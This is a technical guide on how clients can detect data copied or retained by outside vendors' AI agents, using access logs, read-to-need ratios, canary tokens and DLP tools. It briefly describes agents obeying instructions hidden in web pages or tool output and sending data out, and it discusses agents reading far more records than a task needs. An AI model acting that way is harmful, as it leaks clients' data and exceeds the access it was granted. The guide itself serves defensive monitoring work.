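# Detecting data copied by delegated AI agents with canary tokens and access logs

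## What a client can and cannot see when an outside agent handles its data

A delegated agent is an AI system that carries out a task for a client, using access to files, mail or databases that the client has granted it. Many such agents run on machines belonging to the company that sells them, the vendor, so the client's data has to go to those machines. The client gets back the finished work, such as a report or a cleaned-up spreadsheet, but that work is no evidence of whether a copy of the data remains on the vendor's machines.

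Most methods for finding such copies predate AI agents. Storage systems record who opened what, companies run software that checks for sensitive data leaving their systems, and people who fear a leak plant false or individually marked information and wait for it to turn up somewhere. All of these methods are harder to apply to a delegated agent, because it has permission to read the data.

Suppose a company has 10,000 customer records in one table and wants a report on the 400 accounts due for renewal. It gives a vendor's agent permission to read the table. The renewal dates are in the records, so the agent has a legitimate reason to open all 10,000. The report it delivers is correct, but it covers only the 400 accounts and contains nothing about what happened to the other 9,600 records. The client would have received the same report whether the vendor erased everything when the task ended,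 kept the whole table in a log that expires next month, or had an employee who sold the list.

### How the data gets there and back

Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents from different makers could hand each other work. The client's software first fetches the remote agent's "card", a small file that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. It then sends a message with the instructions. The remote side usually opens a task with an identifier, reports the task's state (such as submitted, working or completed), and at the end returns the output, called an "artifact". *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare's (2026) guide to the current version, explains that the remote agent is opaque to the client, which gets the card, the identifier and the states but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The "completed" state means that the task finished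 and carries no information about the data.

The client can attach the records to the message or give the agent a credential for the system that holds them. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets an agent pause in the middle of a task, describe the login it needs, and wait while the client obtains the credential separately and sends it on. Once logged in, the agent requests records without further action by the client, and the client's database sends copies to the vendor's machines. Software there puts the text into a prompt, a model (often a third company's) processes the prompt, and the agent builds the report from the answers. Of these steps, only the request to the database passes through a system that the client runs.

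IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists opacity among the protocol's privacy benefits, since agents can cooperate without revealing their internal memory or proprietary logic. This mainly protects the vendor's privacy, and it also means the client cannot see its own records once they are in the agent's memory. The client can see no more if the vendor uses its own connector instead of A2A, unless the vendor chooses to share its internal logs.

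### Where a copy can stay

The first place is the agent's own memory. Pydantic's *fasta2a*, a software library for building A2A servers, has a storage component that saves each task with its artifacts and message history. It also saves the conversation's context in whatever form suits the agent. An agent needs a record of earlier messages to pick up a task where it left off, but any customer records in those messages stay in the store until someone deletes them. The vendor may also log prompts to find faults in its product, which creates a second copy elsewhere.

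The model provider holds the next copy. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a safety need requires it. It keeps uploaded files, agent data and vector stores (searchable document collections) until the customer deletes them, and a deleted vector store stays on its servers for another 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* states that the company ordinarily deletes API data within 30 days, with exceptions. One exception is transcripts of agent sessions that Anthropic hosts, which persist until the customer deletes them, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Containers in which a model runs code can hold data for up to 30 days. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a session, the company may keep it for up to two years.

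Many vendors answer questions about how they handle client data by citing zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to store the content of a request after answering it. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, ZDR does not cover features that need storage to work. Anthropic does not block those features for customers with a ZDR arrangement, but the data a customer uses with them falls outside the arrangement. The customer here is the vendor, so one of the vendor's programmers can turn on such a feature, such as code execution, without any visible change on the client's side.

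Whether a client's data is retained also depends on which model the agent uses. Under its *Covered Models* policy, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its strongest models, among them Claude Fable 5.2, for at least 30 days by default. It offers a temporary exception to some eligible customers, and certain products built on Claude may extend that exception to their own business customers. The policy took effect on June 9, 2026, and applied even to organizations that already had zero data retention (ZDR), including those that use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. A vendor that promised ZDR in May and switched to the new model in June would have needed the exception to keep its promise. A client promised ZDR should therefore ask which model the agent runs on and which features it calls.

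An agent may send part of a record to an outside tool, such as a search service or a document converter, and the client may not know that the tool exists. These subcontractors hold their copies under their own rules, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic extends its retention terms to data sent to them.

Data is hardest to take back once a model has been trained on it, because deleting the training file does not undo the training. OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API since March 1, 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic requires the customer's express permission. Here too, the customer is normally the vendor, so the vendor can give permission regardless of what it has agreed with the client. Neither company's policy covers a model that the vendor trains itself.

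### Five events that people run together

A remote agent cannot read a record without receiving a copy, so it is not useful to ask only whether the agent copied the data. The word "copy" can refer to five different events, which differ in whether the client has normally agreed to them.

| Event | In the example | Usual standing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The agent requests a record and the database delivers it | Permitted, within the access the client granted |
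| Temporary copying | Records sit in memory, prompts and working files while the agent looks for the 400 | Permitted, as far as the task needs it |
| Retention | Records are still on some machine when the task no longer needs them | A contract may forbid it or set a time limit; safety logs and legal duties are common exceptions |
| Disclosure | Records reach another company or person | Permitted for approved subcontractors, usually forbidden otherwise |
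| Use | Someone acts on what the records contain | Permitted for the renewal report; a contract may forbid every other purpose, including training |

There is no clear line between temporary copying and retention. Anthropic holds the contents of one conversation feature only in memory, encrypted, and deletes them within an hour of last use. Most people would call that temporary. OpenAI's prompt cache, which stores a model's intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them, can last 24 hours. A 30-day log is retention in the ordinary sense, though the contract may well allow it. If a contract forbids "retention" without giving a number of hours or days, the vendor and the client may discover later that they meant different things.

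When a vendor handles personal data for a client, the law sets some of the contract's terms. Under Article 28 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, the vendor may act only on the client's documented instructions. It needs written authorization before it brings in a subcontractor, must bind that subcontractor to the same duties, and remains liable if the subcontractor fails to meet them. It must also allow audits, including inspections. If the vendor starts deciding for itself what the data is for, the law treats it as a controller, which is responsible for the processing in its own right. The United Kingdom has kept the regulation in nearly the same form.

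Article 28 also requires the vendor to delete or return the data, as the client prefers, and to delete existing copies unless the law requires it to store them. This duty begins only when the service ends, which with a yearly subscription can be many months after the renewal report. A client that wants deletion after each task therefore has to write that into the contract. California's rules, which Prighter's *Contract Requirements for Service Providers and Contractors* reproduces, similarly require the contract to name a specific purpose for processing the data, and a general reference to the whole agreement is not enough. For data that is not personal, such as source code or price lists, the client depends largely on whatever confidentiality terms it negotiated.

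Any of the last three events can happen without the other two. For example, a forgotten log may retain data that nobody has used. A vendor could also forward the 9,600 records to a data broker and erase its own copy the same day, and an inspector who searched its servers a month later would find no copy. The client can observe the reading directly because its own database delivers the records. The other four events take place on machines the client does not control, and it learns of them only if the vendor tells it, an audit finds evidence, or the data turns up somewhere the client can look.

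### The instruments

An access log records who requested which item in a storage, mail or database system, and when. The level of detail depends on the system. For example, a detailed log might show that a vendor's account read 10,000 records on a certain afternoon, but an honest agent would leave the same entries as one that copied the data.

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software inspects data in use, in storage or in transit and blocks or reports transfers that break a rule. The client authorized the transfer to the vendor, so it breaks no rule. The client's DLP software also does not run on the vendor's machines.

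A honeytoken is planted data with no legitimate use, so any use of it signals that something went wrong. The word dates from February 21, 2003, when Augusto Paes de Barros, a security specialist, used it on a mailing list about intrusion detection. The list was discussing honeypots, which are decoy computers that nobody has a reason to contact, and he asked why the decoy couldn't be an account or a document instead. Lance Spitzner, who ran much of the early work on honeypots, forwarded the message to a second list the same day (Spitzner, 2003, *HoneyTokens*). Thieves had been taking millions of card numbers from databases whose owners noticed nothing for weeks or months. By April, Spitzner had proposed inserting false numbers among the real ones and watching for them (Spitzner, 2003, *Honeytokens and detection*).

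Spitzner's fuller account followed in July, in a paper on the site of Symantec (2003), a security company. Its best-known example is a hospital that adds a record for a patient named John F. Kennedy. No such patient exists, so an employee who opens the record is almost certainly snooping. Spitzner did not consider the principle new, and mentioned mapmakers who drew invented towns to catch competitors copying their maps. He expected honeytokens to be most useful against insiders, who have legitimate access to the system, and a delegated agent has much in common with them. But an agent with permission to read 10,000 records will open a false one along with the rest, so opening it is not evidence of misuse. The record would suggest copying if it turned up later somewhere else, such as in someone's mailing campaign.

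A canary token is a honeytoken that alerts its owner when someone opens, contacts or uses it. A simple example is an email address that appears only in one false customer record, so any message to it is a warning. Cliff Stoll used a similar trap with a postal address while tracking a German hacker, as he describes in *The Cuckoo's Egg*. He planted files that invited readers to write to the address for more documents, and someone on the intruder's side did.

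The canary trap is used when several people have received the same secret. Each suspect gets a slightly different version, so a leaked version shows whose copy it came from. Tom Clancy named the method in his 1987 novel *Patriot Games*, though British intelligence officers had long used it as the "barium meal test". Spitzner's paper describes a variant for company email, in which each executive's inbox contains a different false login. If an intruder tries one, the company can tell whose email he has been reading. A client that sends its customer table to two vendors can likewise mark each copy differently.

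## Why access logs record a read but not a copy

A client that wants to check on a delegated agent usually starts with the access log, because most storage systems can produce one. The log is good evidence of what the agent read, but because of the way a server delivers a file, it contains almost nothing about what happened to the data afterwards.

### What the server can record

Suppose the agent needs one customer's file. Its software, running on the vendor's machine, sends the client's server a request that names the file and carries a credential. The server checks that the credential permits the read, then sends the file. It also logs the account, file, time and result, and sometimes the number of bytes. The vendor's machine now holds a complete copy, which the software may drop from memory or write to disk. Neither step involves the client's server, so the server logs neither. A more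 detailed log would not distinguish a vendor that discards the file from one that keeps it, because they act differently only after the server has sent it.

Storage systems do log a copy when they make it themselves. S3, Amazon's file-storage service, has a command that duplicates a file inside the service. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 server access log format*, each use produces one record for the read and another for the write. Google's *Drive log events* describes a "Source Copy" event, which Google Drive records on the original file. Drive marks the event as external if someone outside the organization copied the file to a location of their own. A client should look for these events, since an agent that is writing a report seldom has a reason to duplicate files. Finding none is only weak evidence that no data was copied, because an agent can read a file and save the text on the vendor's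 disk without using the storage system's copy command.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes a related problem with agents that obey instructions hidden in a web page or in a tool's output. After such an instruction has led an agent to send data out, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call". (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that one program accepts from another.) Anthropic's engineers respond by inspecting what a tool returns before the model reads it, although this slows the agent down and does not catch everything.

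In Anthropic's example, the call that leaked the data appears in a log, even if nothing marks it as a leak. A client that uses an outside vendor is worse off, because when the vendor's machine passes on data it received earlier, the client's log records the earlier read but not the leak.

### "View", "download" and reads by a program

Many logs have one event for viewing a file and another for downloading it. These events record which function of the product someone used, but both functions send the content, so a view can lead to a copy just as a download can. An agent that works through the API may use neither function.

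| System | A person views an item | A person downloads it | A program reads it through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 | GetObject | GetObject | GetObject |
| SharePoint and OneDrive | FileAccessed or FilePreviewed | FileDownloaded | Find out with a test file |
| Exchange Online mail | MailItemsAccessed, type "bind" | MailItemsAccessed, type "sync", when desktop Outlook fetches a folder | MailItemsAccessed, normally type "bind" |
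| Google Drive | View, though some previews count as Download | Download | Item content accessed |
| SQL database | The text of the query | The text of the query | The text of the query |

**Amazon S3.** S3 has a single operation for fetching a stored file, so its logs don't distinguish a download from any other read. AWS, the Amazon division that runs S3, offers two logs of these requests. One is from its auditing service, CloudTrail, which classes reads and writes of individual files as "data events". According to AWS's *Logging data events*, CloudTrail does not record data events by default and charges extra for them. AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* notes that they also don't appear on CloudTrail's Event history page, so an administrator who checks only that page will find no file reads even after turning on data event logging.

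CloudTrail does not record data events, such as file reads, by default, which can leave a client without the evidence it most needs. cloudonaut's *AWS CloudTrail* describes an investigation into a leaked AWS credential. The log showed that nobody had used the credential to change the cloud infrastructure. It could not show whether anyone had used it to download sensitive files from S3, because CloudTrail had not been recording data events. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* lists a price of $0.10 per 100,000 events, so logging 10,000 file reads would have cost one cent.

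A CloudTrail record gives the requester's user or role, session, network address and software, and whether the requester logged in with a second factor. It also gives the name of the file and its bucket, which is S3's term for a top-level container. For some operations, including GetObject, the record may include the number of bytes sent, in the bytesTransferredOut field.

The other log, server access logging, has regular fields for the bytes sent and the full size of the file. AWS's *Log format in CloudWatch Logs* gives a sample record from April 29, 2026, in which a role named DataAnalystRole fetches a quarterly summary. Both fields contain 1,048,576, so S3 sent the whole file. If S3 had sent only part of it, the bytes-sent field would contain a smaller number. The record has no field for what DataAnalystRole did with the file after receiving it.

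By default, Microsoft 365's audit log covers the documents an organization keeps in SharePoint and OneDrive. Microsoft lists FileAccessed, FilePreviewed and FileDownloaded as separate events, but warns that the difference between previewing and accessing a file does not reliably show what the user intended. A browser that fetches files in advance can produce a preview event for a document that never appeared on anyone's screen. To find out which of these events a particular agent produces, a client can have the vendor's software read one harmless file and then search the log for that file's name.

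Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, logs all reading as one event, MailItemsAccessed, which has two types. A "bind" is access to an individual message, and its record includes the message's identifier. A "sync" is a bulk transfer of mail to a desktop version of Outlook. A single sync can cover so many messages that Exchange logs only the folder, and Microsoft's guide for investigators advises them to assume that an intruder who synced a folder has everything in it. The guide adds that the intruder can then disconnect the computer from the internet and read the mail there, which Exchange cannot audit. Exchange also cannot audit what a vendor's machine does with mail after reading it, whether the read was logged as a bind or a sync.

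An agent that uses Microsoft's modern mail API should produce binds, which leave a list of the messages it fetched. This is less certain for an agent that uses IMAP, an older mail protocol. The guide says that Exchange records syncs only for desktop Outlook, but Microsoft's list of activities also mentions syncs through IMAP. Here too, a short test before the task is safer than relying on the documentation.

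Google Drive's logs don't clearly separate viewing from downloading, even when a person uses Drive. Previewing a file in the mobile app, for example, counts as a download. For programs, the distinction largely disappears, because Google logs reads through its API only as "Item content accessed", not as views or downloads. A search for downloads alone could miss everything an agent had read. Searches should still include downloads, because Google's description of the log's API method field mentions third-party apps that produce them.

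Drive also logs searches, including those made through its public API, with the query text. This can be useful evidence of why an agent opened a file. A log that shows an agent searching for renewal notices and opening the results is more reassuring than one that shows it opening every file in the company's shared folders.

The 10,000 customer records in the running example are in a database table. A conventional query log for an SQL database records the account, time and text of each query, but not the rows returned. A program that displays the customer table can send exactly the same query as one that saves it, so the log does not distinguish viewing from downloading.

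One request for the whole table produces one log entry, whether the table has ten rows or 10,000. To learn how many records the query returned, the client has to run it again on a backup from that day or use an auditing tool that counts rows. Some databases, including the open-source database PostgreSQL, do not log the text of successful queries by default. In Amazon's cloud, CloudTrail can record activity on individual items in DynamoDB, one of Amazon's databases, and requests made to relational databases through the RDS Data API. Both are also data events, so the client has to turn them on.

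### Setting up the log before the task

A client cannot recover entries that its systems never wrote, so most of the work comes before the agent starts.

The client should first turn on the right events and check that they arrive. On S3, it makes sense to use both CloudTrail and server access logs, because they have different weaknesses. AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* recommends CloudTrail for individual files. CloudTrail delivers data events about every five minutes and lets the client verify that nobody has altered the log files. Server access logs arrive within a few hours and offer no such verification, but they have regular size fields and include requests with invalid credentials, which CloudTrail omits. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* explains that S3 may miss some requests for about an hour after the client turns on server access logging, so the client should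 turn it on a day in advance. It can then read one known file from a test account and confirm that the log entry contains the right name, identity and size.

Filters need the same check because many organizations configure CloudTrail to leave out frequent, low-value events to save money. A filter that keeps only changes to files would leave out every read.

#### A separate identity for each vendor and task

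The log records each read under the credential the agent presented. If two vendors share a credential, or a vendor uses an employee's, the client may not be able to tell their reads apart.

In SharePoint, for example, when an application logs in with its own organization-wide permissions, the audit record can list the user as "app@sharepoint". Microsoft's own functions, such as retention policies, appear under the same name. Microsoft suggests checking other fields, such as the application's display name, which may identify the program responsible. Giving the vendor a dedicated user account should prevent most of this confusion.

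In Google Drive, an application can act on behalf of an employee through what Google calls domain-wide delegation. The log then lists the employee's email address as the actor, and only the Impersonation and App ID fields show that a program read the file. The client should register a separate application for each vendor so that each has its own App ID. It should also avoid sharing files through open links, because Drive does not log views by people who are not signed in to a Google account.

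On AWS, a client can create a role for each vendor and issue temporary credentials under a session name for each task. The requester field in the log then contains both names, such as "vendor-a" and "renewals-december". The client should issue the credentials itself or fix the session name by policy, because otherwise the vendor may be able to choose the name. A requester can also add its own label to an S3 request, which S3 copies into the server access log. These labels help with sorting entries but don't prove identity, because the requester writes them.

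Anthropic does something similar in Claude Cowork, its agent for desktop computers. Anthropic says the virtual machine where Cowork runs code receives a token for one session, with fewer rights than the user has. An administrator can revoke that token without affecting the user's own login.

Ending an identity when its task ends also makes any later attempt to use its credential suspicious in itself, much like the use of a planted credential. If someone tries the December credential on S3 in February, the client would need server access logs to find the attempt, because CloudTrail does not deliver records of requests with invalid credentials.

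Per-task identities link a read to the vendor that held the credential, but not to the subcontractor or model provider that received the data next.

#### Where to keep the log, and for how long

The agent's credential should not permit changes to the log, or a manipulated agent could alter or delete the record of its actions. The simplest arrangement is to send the log to a separate account that no vendor can access. CloudTrail can collect the logs of a whole organization in one central bucket, and its validation feature lets the client check whether the log files have since been changed. S3's server access logs normally have to stay in the same account as the files they describe, but a client can send them elsewhere through CloudWatch Logs, another AWS service, for a fee.

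When a vendor reads a client's bucket from its own AWS account, CloudTrail can deliver the event to both accounts. If the vendor and client have both turned on data events, they hold matching records, which are useful if they later disagree about what the agent read.

A leak can take longer to surface than the default storage period for access logs. Microsoft keeps standard audit records for 180 days, and Google keeps Drive events for about six months. If the customer list turned up for sale a year after the task, neither company's default log would still include the read. AWS clients decide how long to keep their log files, and AWS gives seven years as an example.

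It is safest to export the relevant entries as soon as the task ends. Google's ordinary export stops at 100,000 rows, which an agent reading a very large archive could exceed in one task. Customers with Google's security investigation tool can export up to 30 million rows.

### Comparing what the agent read with what it needed

With a reliable log and a separate identity, the client can calculate a read-to-need ratio:

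*read-to-need ratio = number of different items the agent read ÷ number of items the task required*

In the running example, the agent read 10,000 records for a report on 400 accounts, so the ratio is 10,000 ÷ 400 = 25. The 9,600 records that it read but did not use in the report are now an unnecessary risk.

The agent may have had a good reason to read so many accounts. If the only way to find the 400 it needed was to look through all 10,000, an honest agent would have the same ratio of 25 as one collecting the customer list for its vendor. The only thing that might distinguish them is whether the agent could have requested less data. Most databases can filter by date before sending anything. If this one could, and the vendor's agent had permission to use the filter, the lowest possible ratio was 1. The client then has grounds to ask why the agent retrieved the whole table, though the reason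 may be careless programming.

Counting bytes can help when counting records does not. Suppose each full record takes up 2,000 bytes, while a customer number and renewal date take up 20. A careful agent could first request those two fields for all 10,000 customers and then fetch the full records of the 400 that matter:

- Careful agent: 10,000 × 20 + 400 × 2,000 = 1,000,000 bytes
- Agent that takes everything: 10,000 × 2,000 = 20,000,000 bytes
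- Full records the report needed: 400 × 2,000 = 800,000 bytes

Both agents accessed all 10,000 records, so both have a ratio of 25 by record count. By bytes, the careful agent's ratio is 1.25 and the other's is still 25. The client can make this comparison only if its log includes sizes or it can reconstruct them from the queries.

The choice of unit also matters when the records are in files. If the client had exported the customer table to a single file on S3, the agent would have needed one file and read one file, so the ratio by number would be 1 even though S3 had delivered all 10,000 customers' records. With one file per customer, the same transfer would have produced 10,000 log entries and a ratio of 25. Dividing data into smaller files therefore makes the log more informative and lets the client grant access more narrowly.

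#### Repeated reads

The number of log entries can exceed the number of different items read, because an agent may fetch the same record several times, for instance after its software crashes and restarts. If it read the whole table twice, a system that logs every item would record 20,000 reads. Dividing that by 400 gives 50, but the vendor would have data on no more customers than after a single read.

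Microsoft's logs can produce the opposite error by undercounting reads. SharePoint and OneDrive do not log another FileAccessed event for the same user and file within five minutes. Exchange combines binds that occur within two minutes into one record and, according to Microsoft, generally removes duplicates that fall within an hour of each other. A client should count the message identifiers inside the mail records, because counting rows could greatly underestimate how many messages the agent fetched.

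The timing of repeated reads is still worth checking. A crash would explain why an agent read the table again ten minutes later. But if the agent reads it again two days after reporting the task complete, there is no obvious explanation, and the client should ask the vendor about it. The dates in the log are enough to find such a case if the identity was used only for that task.

#### Setting a threshold

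No particular ratio separates honest agents from dishonest ones. A client can roughly estimate the normal ratio for a task by running it several times, or by giving it to two vendors under separate identities. If the ratio for the renewal report is usually close to 1 but rises to 25 one month, something has changed, even if it is only the version of the vendor's software. To help with this comparison, a client can run a query from AWS's guide after every task to add up the operations and gigabytes downloaded for each identity.

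The client should write down the expected number of items before the task begins, because afterwards it is too easy to assume the agent needed everything it read. Some tasks have no sensible number to write down. For example, an agent asked to look for anything unusual in the client's accounts has to read all of them, so the ratio is close to 1 however the vendor treats the data.

#### What the client can conclude about exposure

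The log is more useful for ruling out copying than for detecting it. A vendor cannot have copied a record through this access if the agent never received it. If the company has a second table of 50,000 former customers and the log contains no reads of it, the company has good reason to exclude those customers from its damage estimate. This can also matter legally. Microsoft notes that, depending on the type of data, organizations may face fines unless they can prove that sensitive information was not exposed.

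The argument depends on the log being complete, and few logs are complete. AWS describes server access logging as "not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests", although it adds that S3 rarely loses a record. AWS's billing reports may include requests that are missing from the log, so a client can compare the two totals. CloudTrail also delivers its records on a best-effort basis. Drive does not log downloads to a browser's offline cache, or files that someone attaches to an email from Gmail. An absent entry is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that the agent did not read an item through a logged route.

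The client can also reduce the ratio by doing part of the work itself. If its own staff select the 400 accounts and give the agent access only to those, the other 9,600 records never reach the vendor. The ratio is then 1, the best possible value, but the vendor could still keep all 400 records.

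## Why data-loss-prevention tools miss copying through authorized access

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software can block a transfer before the data leaves, whereas an access log is useful only after a read has happened. The software blocks a transfer only if it recognizes the data as sensitive and a rule forbids the transfer. When a vendor's agent reads the customer table with the client's permission, no rule forbids the transfer, so the software doesn't block it.

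### How DLP recognizes a customer record

Suppose one of the 10,000 records belongs to Ana Petrov, customer 20718. It contains her email address, the card number 4111 1111 1111 1111, a renewal date of January 12 and a salesperson's note that she will probably leave if the price goes up. DLP products recognize such a record in four main ways, and most products combine several.

A pattern rule matches data by its shape. A rule for payment cards might look for four groups of four digits, which would also match many order numbers. Sophos, a security company that supplies DLP technology, describes two ways to reduce these false matches. Some products require a phrase such as "credit card" nearby, but they miss card numbers in documents without one. Others test the check digit. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds up all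 the digits. The total is divisible by 10 for a valid card number, and it is 30 for Petrov's. A random number has a one in ten chance of passing, which fits Sophos's estimate that the test removes about 90% of false matches. Pattern rules would find Petrov's card number and email address, but not the salesperson's note, which has no particular shape.

Exact data matching compares outgoing text with the client's real records. The software computes a short code, called a hash, for each value in the customer table, then hashes the words in each outgoing message and looks for matches. A rule usually requires several values from the same row, because many people are named "Petrov" but "Petrov" next to "20718" almost certainly identifies the customer whose row contains both. False alarms are therefore rare. The method misses customers who joined after the client last updated the index of hashes.

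Document fingerprinting suits longer texts, such as contracts. The software splits a document into short, overlapping runs of words and stores hashes of some of them. If half of a contract's hashes turn up in an email, someone has probably pasted in half of the contract. Petrov's record alone is too short for this to work well, but a second copy of the whole exported table would match.

A classifier is a model trained on examples to estimate how likely a text is to be sensitive. It could flag the salesperson's note as confidential even though the note contains no identifier. It also flags some harmless texts and misses some sensitive ones, so an administrator has to choose how high the estimated likelihood must be before the software blocks anything.

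### How accurate the checks are

Researchers measure detection with two fractions:

- *precision = correct alarms ÷ all alarms*
- *recall = sensitive items found ÷ all sensitive items present*

Most of the independent tests include Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that combines pattern rules with a model for recognizing names. Presidio only detects and masks data, so it is one component of a DLP system.

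Presidio's accuracy depends heavily on the type of data. In a test reported in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), it found every email address without a false alarm. For locations, both precision and recall were between 0.52 and 0.62. It found every date that counted as personal data, but about 87 of every 100 dates it masked were harmless (a precision of 0.13). A renewal report has a date on nearly every line, so an alarm for dates would be useless there.

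How much a missed item matters depends on what the client does with a match. To block a bulk transfer, the software needs to recognize only a few records, and even a tool that misses three numbers in ten would almost certainly find some among 400. Misses matter much more in redaction because every missed item stays in the text. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports 2,342 US Social Security numbers in a collection of 400,000 scanned documents used to test document classification. A tool with a recall of 0.97 would leave about 70 of those numbers in the text, and one with a recall of 0.70 about 700.

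Newer methods use language models to take context into account. Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025), in *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, had a model identify the type of data in each column of a table and then judge from the rest of the table whether it was sensitive. For example, an address column might list customers' homes or the company's own offices. On a test set of 66 tables with 2,061 columns, this method had 94% recall, compared with 63% for the commercial tools, and produced fewer false alarms.

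A client shouldn't assume that any of these figures apply to its own data. DLPTest, a site for testing DLP, suggests collecting samples that should trigger the policy and samples that shouldn't, running both through the channel being tested with blocking turned off, and counting the errors. For a vendor's agent, choosing the channel is the hard part, because the client's DLP may not be connected to the channel the agent uses.

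### What happens when the reader has permission

DLP can run in several places. Palo Alto Networks, which sells it, concedes that no single arrangement covers everything. The vendor's agent is an awkward case for all of them:

| Where DLP runs | What it inspects | When the vendor's agent reads the customer table |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's device | Files, copied text and uploads on that device | The data does not pass through the device |
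| The client's network | Traffic entering and leaving the network | The data passes through only if the database is on that network |
| Cloud storage or a cloud database | Stored data and who has access to it | The software can find Petrov's record and the vendor's access, which the client approved |
| The entrance to an AI service | Prompts from accounts the client controls | The prompts come from the vendor's account |

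If the client keeps its database in Amazon's cloud and the vendor's machines are in Google's, the records travel from one cloud to the other without passing through the client's office network. A DLP system on that network therefore can't inspect them.

If the client closes this gap by sending all database traffic through its own inspection point, the software will immediately recognize Petrov's record and the other 9,999. But it will also block the renewal report task unless the client makes an exception for the vendor. The software can then record that an approved vendor received customer data, but this adds little to what the access log already shows. It cannot determine that the report needs only 400 of the records unless someone writes that into a rule.

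The exception may also allow more than the client intended. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that data sent to an approved destination does not necessarily go to the client's own account there. Many companies can share one web address at a large cloud service, and a rule that checks only the address treats all their accounts alike. If a service offers a setting that limits traffic to named accounts, the client should use it.

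The vendor may run its own DLP on the machines where any later copying happens, and a client can reasonably require this in the contract. It could stop a dishonest vendor employee from emailing the customer list to a competitor, but it would not stop the vendor from keeping the list in its own storage, and any alarm would go to the vendor's staff.

Even a client that could inspect everything leaving the vendor would have trouble detecting summaries. Suppose someone at the vendor writes that "one customer whose contract ends in mid-January will probably leave over the price". A competitor would find that useful, but the sentence has no card number, email address or customer name. It matches no row of the table and shares no run of words with the original record, though a classifier might catch it.

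The benchmark *REDACT* (2026), which tests the detection of personal information in several languages, gives some idea of how likely that is. Presidio found only 2% of identifiers that appeared in partial form. It found 7% of the most sensitive items, while GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Language models are the better choice for reworded text, but these two still missed about a quarter of the most sensitive items. Both are older models, so current ones may do better.

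### What DLP is good for, and how to help it

DLP tools work best against accidental leaks. An employee who attaches the wrong spreadsheet to an email usually doesn't try to hide it, and the file passes through a device or network that the client controls. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from March 2023, when Samsung employees pasted semiconductor source code and other confidential material into ChatGPT. DLP software with fingerprints of the source code could have caught such a paste if it was inspecting what employees entered in the browser.

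DLP is also good at finding known identifiers in places where they shouldn't be. Before a task starts, a client can scan the folder it plans to share, find a list of card numbers saved among the renewal letters, and remove it so that the vendor's agent never reads it. This may be the most valuable use of DLP for a client that hires outside agents, and it doesn't require catching anyone copying data.

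If the client had granted access to only 400 accounts, a request for any other record would have broken a rule, and the database could have refused it. Monitoring would also have been easier, because any attempt to read more would have stood out. DLP vendors and operators could therefore fairly blame the broad permission rather than their software. But a narrower grant would have protected only the other 9,600 customers, since the 400 accounts could still have been copied through authorized access.

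Redacting data before the agent gets access can also give the remaining 400 some protection. To find which contracts are due, an agent needs customer numbers and renewal dates but not names, card numbers or salespeople's notes. The client can give it a table without those columns and put the names back when the report arrives. A vendor that kept this table would have only numbers and dates, which are worth much less than a customer list. Removing whole columns is also more reliable than searching text for personal data, because it doesn't depend on a detector finding every instance.

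Free text is harder to redact. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a tool that replaces personal data in a prompt with invented substitutes and restores the real values in the model's answer. In its own evaluation, no personal data reached the model in 1,124 queries. With a sample of that size, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 0.27% (3 ÷ 1,124, the usual 95% limit when a test finds no failures). If the same limit applied to customer records, up to 27 of the 10,000 could leak. Redaction also has to leave enough information for the agent to do its task. An agent that writes personal letters to customers who might leave needs the details of their complaints, which may be the most sensitive part of the record.

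A volume limit is cruder, but it requires no understanding of the data. If the renewal report should need about 400 records, the client can cut off the vendor's access at 500. The limit should apply to the whole task, because an agent allowed 500 records a day could read the full table in 20 days. A limit of 500 for the task would have stopped the agent in the running example long before it had read everything. It would also stop an honest agent with inefficient software, and the client would have to work out why the agent had hit the limit.

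### Inference hooks: DLP at the entrance to Claude

Since August 5, 2026, Claude Enterprise customers have been able to place their own DLP tools between their staff and the model. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Inference hooks* (2026), calls the feature inline data loss prevention, meaning the request waits while the tool checks it.

When an employee submits a prompt, Anthropic's servers hold it and send the conversation to a server that the client or its security supplier runs. That server replies "allow" or "deny", by default within five seconds. If it replies "deny", the prompt never reaches the model and the employee gets an explanation. *Claude Enterprise Inference Hooks* (Levi, 2026), a review on the site of the security company Mint Security, compares this with competing products. Google and Microsoft also offered inline checks in August, but ran them on their own systems using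 rules the client set. OpenAI had no inline check for ChatGPT Enterprise, only an export of activity afterwards. Anthropic's version lets the client run any analysis, including exact matching against its own customer table.

#### What the client's server receives and decides

According to *Inference hooks*, the overview in Anthropic's product documentation, the client's server receives the text of the conversation and any attachments, along with Claude's requests to outside tools and the results. It does not receive images or original files, so a screenshot of Petrov's record goes unchecked. It receives each of Claude's answers only with the employee's next prompt, after the employee has already seen the answer.

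The server can only allow or deny, so if Petrov's card number appears once in a long report, the server can't remove the number and let the rest through. A denial also comes too late to keep the data from Anthropic, because the check runs on Anthropic's servers. On claude.ai, a blocked message stays in the conversation, and the usual retention rules apply to it.

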